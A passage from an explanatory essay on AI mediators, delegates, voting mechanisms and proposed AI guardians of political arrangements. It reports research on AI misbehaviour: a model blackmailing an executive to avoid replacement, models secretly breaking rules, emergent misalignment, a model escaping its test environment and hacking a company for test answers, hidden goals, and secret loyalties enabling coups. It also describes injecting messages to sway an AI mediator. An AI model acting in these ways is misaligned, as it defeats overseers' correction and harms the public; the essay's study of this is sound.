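A participant could also try to manipulate the AI directly. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested this by replacing one person's opinion in data from the British experiment with a message meant to sway the AI. With one small model, the position in the group's statement changed 57.9% of the time. Evenly divided groups, which most need a fair mediator, were the easiest to swing.

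Three defences together cut this to 20.2%: screening out suspicious messages, reducing opinions to a standard summary, and training the model to count positions before writing. The defences also changed the position of about 15% of statements when nobody was manipulating the process. Screening alone caught over 99% of the planted messages, but 47.7% of statements still changed. The small model therefore seems to have already been bad at counting opinions, so 57.9% probably overstates how much a manipulator could achieve. But Gudiño-Rosero points out that anyone can study a published screening tool and look for ways around it.

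The AI can also steer the participants. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide $7,200 of real money among charities. AI facilitators didn't increase agreement significantly, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. People preferred having a facilitator and mostly said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the researchers measured participation as just as unequal. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI influenced the result. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that a facilitator is neutral.

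*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 1,475 people in 281 groups, in which an AI facilitator got people to share more information but, like a human facilitator, had no significant effect on the final decision. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it.

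None of these experiments had real participants secretly coordinate to capture a mediator, which is what a faction with a lot at stake would do.

### Letting AI design the redistribution

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had AI write the rules for sharing money. Four players received coins in each of ten rounds and could put some of them into a common pot, which grew by 60%. One player got 10 coins a round, and the other three each got between 2 and 10. If the players split the pot equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, so each player does best by keeping their coins while the others contribute.

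The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then trained an AI to find the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. Finally, real people played under both the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

The table shows the payouts under the three rival rules if the rich player put in 5 of 10 coins and each poor player put in both of their coins. The pot would then grow from 11 coins to 17.6.

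| Rival rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets | Votes for the AI's rule against this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to the coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule was closest to the last of these, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It won 63.3% of the votes against human referees trained and paid to win votes. But when inequality was greatest, the AI's rule did no better than the last rival in the table.

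In another version, the researchers trained the AI on simulated players who only tried to maximise their own money. This AI's rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of people preferred the original AI's rule.

The rich player's power to withhold coins therefore limited what the majority could take. After transformative AI, the owners of the machines might still have that power, but most people would have nothing to put in. A rule that rewards people for giving a large fraction of what they have does little for someone who has nothing. The game also didn't test whether a powerful player could get the rule changed, because the experimenter always paid what the rule required.

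### Delegates that vote for you

Few people have time to study every policy, so an AI that knows their views could do it for them. Gudiño-Rosero tested this during Brazil's 2022 presidential election with volunteers who chose between pairs drawn from 67 of the two main candidates' policies. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the others better than a rule that assumed everyone favoured their own side's policies.

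*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) put AI delegates on a public website. Each delegate interviewed its user, kept notes, and then joined debates, wrote opinions and ranked statements while the user was away. By May 2026, 159 delegates had written 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing users on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, although nearly all the delegates had substantial notes. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

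Users could correct their delegates at any time, but only 8 of 91 did. Some may have been satisfied, but the delegates' similar opinions suggest that the underlying model's views were partly replacing the users' own, and few users seem to have been checking.

Errors that favor the same side are much more dangerous than random ones. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) warns that such errors can change the winner of a close simulated election. Suppose rural people make up 30% of voters and their AI delegates wrongly vote for the Blue party instead of the Red party 3% of the time. That moves 0.9% of all votes and shifts the margin by 1.8 points, without anyone intending to rig the election. Someone trying to rig it would only need to influence the few companies whose models most delegates run on.

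Delegates would still help people who currently don't vote. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes AI representatives that vote on shareholders' behalf, which could give millions of small owners under universal basic capital some influence over managers.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) considers AI that votes for what is good for you in the long run, even when you would have voted differently. A trustee like this could resist a tempting promise, such as a large dividend just before an election. But it would be harder to check, because when it votes differently than you would, you can't easily tell whether its judgment is better than yours or someone has tampered with it.

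### Forecasters that voters can trust

In *AI 2040*, AI forecasters win over voters. Astral Codex Ten describes them as part of an ecosystem of advisers that the media would also use. Basic versions already exist. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger asked one whether a new initiative would halve the frequency of colds by 2040. It judged this very unlikely, in an answer that cited 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8.

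People can check an AI forecaster's record against what happens, which gives its owner a reason to keep it honest. But a forecast about a policy that nobody adopts can't be tested. And even if an AI predicts that halving the dividend will make everyone richer, and the government halves it, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. A company could also run an honest forecaster for years and tamper with it once, when a very valuable law is at stake.

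Good forecasts also won't reach everybody at the same time. According to Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, AI companies and governments are likely to have a big advantage when transformative AI first arrives. Better information helps the public see a betrayal coming, but it also helps a faction plan one. For example, a government that wanted to cut the dividend could use its forecasts to find out how large a cut voters would tolerate.

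### Paying for votes with squares

An ordinary vote doesn't show how strongly a voter feels, so a majority that hardly cares can defeat a minority that cares a great deal. Quadratic voting, which the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl developed, lets people buy votes with a budget of credits. Casting n votes on an issue costs n² credits, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

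Under quadratic voting, the total price is the square of the number of votes, so the fifth vote costs 9 credits (25 minus 16) and the tenth costs 19. Someone who values each vote at 9 credits will buy five, and someone who values each at 19 will buy ten. People who care roughly twice as much buy twice as many votes, so the total reflects how much everybody cares. If every vote cost 1 credit, someone who cared slightly more than the others could spend everything on one issue. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019 to rank spending bills, giving each member 100 credits.

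Quadratic voting is vulnerable to collusion. One person who spends 10,000 credits gets 100 votes, but if they could split those credits among 100 allies, each ally could cast ten votes, for a total of 1,000. Fake accounts would work as well as allies if the organisers can't tell them from real people. AI makes both kinds of cheating easier, because agents can coordinate with little effort and imitate people convincingly.

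### What happened at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used a related method called quadratic funding since 2019. Donors give small sums to projects, and a matching pool adds more. To find a project's total, you add up the square roots of the donations and square the result. One person who gives $100 gets the project no match, because the square root of 100 is 10, and 10 squared is 100. A hundred people who give $1 each bring it 100² = $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. (In practice, Gitcoin scales all the matches down to fit the pool.)

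Quadratic funding favours projects that many people value, and Gitcoin has distributed more than $60 million through its grants programme. But one person can split $100 across a hundred accounts and appear to be a hundred donors. Some people created fake accounts, and some projects rewarded their donors. Other people donated to many projects in the hope that those projects would later give their supporters valuable tokens.

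Gitcoin responded by asking donors for evidence that they were real people, and from 2022 it scored that evidence with a system called Gitcoin Passport. It later reduced matches for groups of donors who gave to the same projects. This makes collusion less profitable, but it also penalises genuine communities whose members like the same projects. Someone at Gitcoin also has to set the thresholds, which gives projects a reason to lobby over them.

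### Capture under automatic rules

Some blockchain organisations have tried to do without trusted officials. People buy tokens that carry votes, and software holds the organisation's money and carries out whatever the token holders approve. This seems to solve Hurwicz's problem of who puts the rules into effect, but it doesn't stop someone from capturing the vote.

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, lost about $182 million in April 2022. An unknown attacker briefly borrowed around $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to gain more than two thirds of the votes, and approved a proposal that handed over the project's reserves. The software followed its rules throughout, and the attacker kept about $76 million. Beanstalk reopened that August after raising new money, and went back to trusting people by giving a small committee the job of carrying out votes.

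The vote at Compound, a lending platform, in July 2024 was slower and entirely public. A group called the Golden Boys, led by an investor known as Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group ran. Two earlier attempts failed, but the third passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

Compound has 10 million tokens, so turnout was about 13%, and less than 7% of the tokens were enough to win. The tokens behind the winning votes were worth about $33 million, but their holders could sell them afterwards, so control cost them far less. Within days, Humpy's group agreed to cancel the $24 million transfer in exchange for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders.

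National elections are better protected than token votes because buying votes is illegal and each person has only one. Quadratic voting wouldn't give token organisations the same protection, since one investor can split their tokens across many accounts. Higher turnout would probably help, and AI delegates that read every proposal could have brought many more votes to Compound's ballot. But if most of those delegates had relied on one company's model, that company could have decided the result without buying any tokens.

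### Who controls the mediator

Whoever chooses a mediator's model and writes its instructions can influence the outcome without breaking any rule. The easiest way is to control the agenda. If the mediator in the earlier example never offered the library, the pool would win 7–3 against the skate park, even though everyone had ranked honestly and six of the ten people preferred the library. Participants might never know what the AI had left out.

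Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. That would catch errors about individuals if people checked, but most Habermolt users didn't. Researchers have already tried some audits on the Habermas Machine. By comparing the text of the opinions and the statements, they found that it first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but tended to give the minority extra weight after receiving the critiques. They also found no sign that bias in its statements explained how people's views had changed.

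An audit like this needs access to the opinions and the drafts, and a government or company running the mediator may not want to share them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics who argue that people must be able to trace, contest and reshape how the system represents their contributions, as well as endorse the final statement. A final vote is still worth having because participants can reject a statement without understanding how the AI wrote it, but they can only accept or reject what the AI offers them.

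A summary of a thousand opinions is hard to check, so Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 people at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then across each group of ten tables, and finally across the ten groups, so people could inspect the statements at every stage.

If each stage simply followed the majority, an organiser who chose the seats could let 22% of the participants outvote the rest. A faction would need only six people at each of six tables in each of six groups, or 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people. Drawing the seats by lot in public would prevent the organiser from arranging this, and the draw would be much easier to check than an AI model.

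A government can also ignore a fair result. In 2019 France convened 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate policies, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". The citizens made 149 proposals, but the government dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how well its decisions had reflected their proposals.

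## A benevolent AI as guardian of the arrangement

The French citizens' assembly had no way to hold Macron to his promise, because the government that made it also decided whether to keep it. Some people would have such promises enforced by an AI that nobody could bribe, threaten or vote out.

### Three versions of the guardian

*AI 2040* puts its guardian in charge of what Scott Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Around 2040, the scenario's governments become very certain that their AIs are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals people intended. The governments then give AIs the final say over nuclear missiles and similar levers of power. Humans keep the policy layer, so the president still runs the country from day to day, but if somebody attempts a coup and orders a launch, the AI refuses. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments hand over this control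 because broken treaties and nuclear wars come from people behaving badly.

The plan doesn't force anyone to hand over control by 2040. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if researchers still hadn't solved alignment, the governments could keep waiting. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan before its release, would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz reports that the plan's authors would too. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls the handover by far the most speculative part of the scenario.

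Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a much more ambitious guardian in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). His example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. The AI would work out everyone's volition on much harder questions by predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

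The AI would act only where these predicted wishes largely agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and a strong, settled preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. If the wishes conflicted too much, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing, so that the attempt failed "visibly and safely".

The programmers could also appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." But a veto allows some steering, because programmers who reject one design can try another. If half of all designs would favour their own side, three tries raise their chance of getting such a design from 50% to 87.5%. Yudkowsky would allow them three tries and warns against going through sixteen.

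The best-known fictional guardians are the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, AIs that run the spaceships and artificial worlds of a civilisation of thirty trillion people. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explains that anyone can call a vote on anything and that machines usually carry out the result. People who crave power play elaborate games instead, and a drone follows each murderer for life to prevent another murder.

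The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Minds as governing the worlds where these people live. On a starship, humans rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", though even an arrogant ship will at least pretend to listen to them.

Other AIs design the Minds to want to live, explore and understand. The Minds seem to treat people well partly because they have a whole galaxy left to explore and want nothing that people own. As their author, Banks can decide that they turn out this way. Somebody building a real guardian would also have to worry that an AI that wants to live may not let anyone switch it off.

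### Why a guardian might keep promises that people break

In the game used throughout, a faction receives 10 a year for honouring the arrangement, or 30 once for breaking it and 4 a year afterwards. If a guardian controls the army, an attempt to seize the 30 fails, so the faction has no reason to try, no matter how impatient it is or how little leverage ordinary people have left.

Putting an AI in charge of the arrangement moves the temptation to exploit it from the faction to the guardian. *Political Economy of Mechanisms* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Michael Golosov and Aleh Tsyvinski, studies the human version of this problem, which is how to design rules when a self-interested ruler will run them. In the paper's model, citizens can remove a ruler who steals, but only afterwards, so they have to make honesty more rewarding for the ruler than theft.

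Suppose the economy produces 100 a year and a ruler can take all of it once before losing office. A ruler who values next year's income at 0.9 times this year's will stay honest for 10 a year, since that income is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 to them over time. A ruler who values it at 0.6 times this year's, perhaps because a rival may soon take over, needs 40 a year. Extra production also raises the necessary payment, because it gives the ruler more to steal. The patient ruler's payment must rise by 1 for every extra 10 produced, which discourages work and investment much as a 10% tax would.

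Acemoglu and colleagues found that this second cost fades over time if the ruler is at least as patient as the citizens. The best scheme pays the ruler more in later years, because a large payment in year ten discourages theft in every year before it. If the ruler is less patient, the cost never goes away.

All of this depends on citizens being able to remove the ruler. A ruler with a robot army could take the 100 every year, and no smaller payment would keep that ruler honest. A guardian that wanted nothing for itself would need no payment, which is the best argument for having one.

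People might also be able to check a guardian's intentions in a way they can't check a politician's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, note that engineers could test an AI in a huge number of simulated crises and perhaps read its thoughts directly. Engineers could also build it to pursue its goals single-mindedly, whereas most people will always care about survival, status or sex as well. If the inspections work, everyone could see what the guardian will later want and so believe its promises, which would solve the commitment problem.

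### What it would leave alone

The guardian in *AI 2040* stops coups, but it would not protect the citizen's dividend, because a government can cut a dividend without a coup. In 2016, Alaska's governor halved the state's dividend with a veto that the state's highest court upheld. A guardian of the sovereignty layer would have had no reason to step in.

A guardian could also enforce the dividend, if a constitution required it. But by *AI 2040*'s figures the dividend takes more than half of national income, so an AI that set its size would decide most of the budget. Voters would lose much of the control over policy that they were supposed to keep.

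The line between the two layers is also hard to draw in a crisis. Suppose both candidates claim to have won an election, and each orders the army to arrest the other. To refuse to help with a coup, the guardian has to decide which of them is the president. If it stays neutral, whoever controls the police determines the result, and if it takes sides, it has chosen the government. *AI 2040* would presumably answer that a trustworthy AI would judge this better than generals do. That may be true, but half the country might not believe it.

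### Guards who watch each other

Hurwicz took the question "Who will guard the guardians?" from the Roman poet Juvenal. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz thought the guards could instead watch one another in a circle, or the chain could end with people who enforce the rules because they believe in them.

The economist David Rahman later worked out how to keep a single guard honest. The employer sometimes secretly tells a worker to slack off and pays the guard a bonus for reporting it. Suppose the guard will stay alert for anything over $4 a day, the employer runs this test on one day in twenty, and the bonus is $100. Watching then earns the guard an average of $5 a day, so the guard has reason to stay alert.

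*AI 2040* uses both ideas. Before the handover, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything an AI does and report anything suspicious to people. Other AIs act as if they were misaligned and constantly attack the security system to find its weak points.

A bonus only works on a guard that wants something, however. If a selfless guardian turned out to have slightly wrong values, people would have nothing to offer it and, once it controlled the weapons, nothing to threaten it with. They would depend entirely on having built it correctly. (In *AI 2040*, people do prepare to bargain with AIs that try to escape, which makes sense only if those AIs want something.)

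A circle of AIs is safe only if its members fail for different reasons. If three members each have an independent 1% chance of being untrustworthy, the chance that all three are is one in a million. If the 1% is instead the chance of a hidden flaw in a training method they share, which would make all three untrustworthy, the chance is one in a hundred. The plan requires companies to publish their training methods, which makes flaws easier to spot but will probably also lead companies to copy one another's methods.

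### An institution that could last millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI comparable to humans would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. To have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly risk of collapse no higher than about 0.7 in a million. *AI 2040* estimates that the yearly risk of collapse for its treaty is about 6%.

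Their argument has three steps:

1. Computers can store a complete AI mind, with its judgments about new situations, and copy it without errors. Human institutions have only written rules, which each generation reads differently.
2. An AI's values might drift as it learns, but people could restart the original version whenever a hard question came up and ask it. They could also regularly reset working AIs, or let many of them vote so that random errors cancelled out.
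3. An institution that had already become the world's strongest military and economic power could use loyal AIs to stop anyone from building a rival.

Such an institution could guard democratic elections or a ban on terrible weapons, but it could equally guard reverence for one religion or the wishes of one small group. Finnveden and colleagues note that some stability may be essential for liberal democracy to survive, and that badly chosen values could be an existential risk if nobody could change them. They claim only that such stability is possible, and leave open whether many people would want to build an institution whose goals they could never change.

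Good intentions can be dangerous when they become permanent. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists, who were ahead of their time, would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and a guardian that faithfully protected their values would still forbid it today.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. That limits the damage from a mistake, but if the guardian retires in 2060, a faction that wants to stop the dividend can spend the 2050s preparing. A better compromise may be an institution that only certain people's decisions can change, which Finnveden and colleagues also consider. The guardian might, for example, accept only changes approved by three quarters of all voters. Its safety would then depend on who counted the votes and whether AI had shaped the voters' beliefs.

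### Who writes its values

*AI 2040* leaves fairly open what should guide AIs. Alexander expects a long debate over how far they should follow government orders, the general will of humanity or their own search for moral truth. The debate would probably end with each country building its own values into its AIs, or leaving the choice to companies and individuals, and with the AIs bargaining over any conflicts.

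Yudkowsky thinks the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose al-Qaeda were building the first superintelligence, and its programmers honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. You couldn't persuade them to adopt your values. The most useful advice they might accept would be to include everyone and consider what people would want if they knew more. They would give you the same advice if you were building it, so each side should follow the advice it would give the other.

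The reasoning is attractive, but it is most persuasive to people who think the other side might win. A company or government that is well ahead can ignore what its rivals would do in its place. The contestants would find it easier to agree while none of them knew who would win, as the founders of the kibbutz did.

Including everyone doesn't guarantee fairness either. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after all that extra thought, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility but refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI in advance, because that would mean the programmers ruling the world, and because anyone who wrote down ten rights would probably get at least three wrong.

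Making the guardian permanent also gives lobbyists a much stronger incentive to influence how it is drafted. In a standard economic model of such contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equal rivals then each spend a quarter of what the prize is worth, so together they waste half of it. Suppose control of the guardian's values is worth 10 a year to each faction, and each values next year at 0.95 times this year. Permanent control is then worth 200, and the two rivals spend 100 fighting for it. Control for ten years is worth about 80, so they spend about 40, but they do so again every ten years, which also costs 100 in present value. Reopening the question every decade therefore saves no money, but it gives the loser another chance.

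### How a faction could take it over

*Liberty by Design* warns that once AI runs an institution, its staff can no longer make it fail by walking out, so its leaders may hold all the power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which a small group could exploit this:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey the head of state and nobody else, so that nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
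- Somebody involved in building an AI could give it a secret loyalty. It would behave normally, perhaps for years, while government departments and the army came to rely on it.
- Company leaders or officials could keep the most capable AIs for themselves, on grounds such as security, and gain a huge advantage in planning, weapons research and hacking.

A guardian AI is an especially valuable target for capture, since whoever shapes its training gains control of everything it controls. Plotters planning a coup with a human army have to win over many officers, any of whom might expose them. With an automated army, one secret loyalty added in training could bring over the whole force at once.

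To test whether outsiders can find such a secret, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal in 2025 and asked four teams to look for it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data found it within three days. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This is good evidence for letting outsiders inspect training, although a conspirator would presumably hide a loyalty more carefully than the researchers hid this goal.

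Kokotajlo compares publishing an AI's training to printing the ingredients on food. If a president secretly ordered companies to make their AIs personally loyal, experts and rival companies could then see it. But when the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked whether openness would stop a president determined to become a dictator, Kokotajlo said it wouldn't be enough. Openness is useful only if someone who still has leverage acts on what the experts see.

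Another safeguard is to train AIs to refuse to take part in a takeover. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them not to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that such takeovers have historically needed, like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It also asks Claude not to resist if the people properly responsible for it want to correct it or shut it down.

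So Claude may refuse an order but shouldn't fight to stay in charge, which makes it a very different guardian from the one in *AI 2040*. This is sensible while nobody can be sure that an AI's values are right, but it also lets whoever controls the company retrain the model or replace it with one that complies. Refusal protects the public only if every sufficiently capable AI refuses and nobody can secretly train one that won't.

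### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

A guardian AI has to behave well in a crisis that its training did not fully cover. Experiments suggest that trained behaviour carries over to new situations, but unreliably and sometimes in unintended ways.

In the most encouraging result, from 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research taught two models to read and reason about a set of rules against deceiving people, then tested them in situations unlike the training. One of them, o3, secretly broke rules or withheld information in 13% of test runs before the training and 0.4% afterwards. A guardian with that failure rate would be far more reliable than any human army if it faced one attempted coup every decade, but it would fail about four times a day if it had a thousand smaller opportunities daily to break its rules.

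The training also made the models better at noticing that they were in a test, which may explain part of the improvement. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 work as an email agent at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. Inspectors who relied on tests that a model can recognize could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

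Values can also spread from training that seems unrelated. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. Afterward, about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of general questions were malicious, and some said that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned a broader lesson from the examples about what kind of assistant it was. This effect could help people who want to teach good character, if they can predict which lesson a model will learn.

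All these models are old now, and more capable ones can still go wrong outside the laboratory. According to 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment in 2026. It then hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to the test.

Kokotajlo's main worry is that a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that its goals are wrong and hide them until it no longer needs to. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people working on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. Kokotajlo is more hopeful if the world follows Plan A, but even then he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on the 2004 proposal, recommends the proposal only to people who are extremely confident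 that they can align an AI on complicated goals.

### Rivals with fewer scruples

Even a perfect guardian might lose to a competitor with worse values. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people and AIs with good values can compete in the long run with rivals that care only about spreading.

One reason for optimism is that a benevolent AI can copy its rival's strategy, building factories and weapons just as fast now and using the proceeds for good later. But people need food and housing in the meantime, and a benevolent AI might refuse to threaten civilians or mistreat AIs that can suffer, while its rival would do both.

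How much generosity slows the growth of the guardian's country depends on whether its payments to citizens stay fixed or grow with the economy. Suppose the country and its rival start out equal, and an economy that reinvests all its income doubles each year. The rival reinvests everything, while the guardian's country starts by giving its citizens a fifth of its income.

| What citizens receive | Size compared with the rival after 10 years | After 20 years |
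|---|---|---|
| The same sum every year | 80% | 80% |
| A fifth of national income every year | 35% | 12% |

Paying citizens a fixed sum would leave the country's economy a fifth smaller than it would otherwise be, but the gap would not keep growing, because the payment would soon become tiny next to the whole economy. By year ten, citizens would be as comfortable as at the start but would receive only about 0.02% of national income. Tying payments to national income would protect people from the slow erosion seen in Iran, but it would put a country with an unrestrained rival at a large disadvantage. Plan A's cap on growth would remove most of that disadvantage as long as the rival kept to it.

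The other solution is for the guardian to have no rivals. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could achieve this with enough surveillance to stop others from building terrible weapons, assembling a competing power or leaving to settle space. But Banks's Culture grew out of an alliance of self-sufficient ships and habitats in space that had broken away from the states and companies that owned them. A guardian strong enough to shut out every worse competitor could also have stopped them from leaving.
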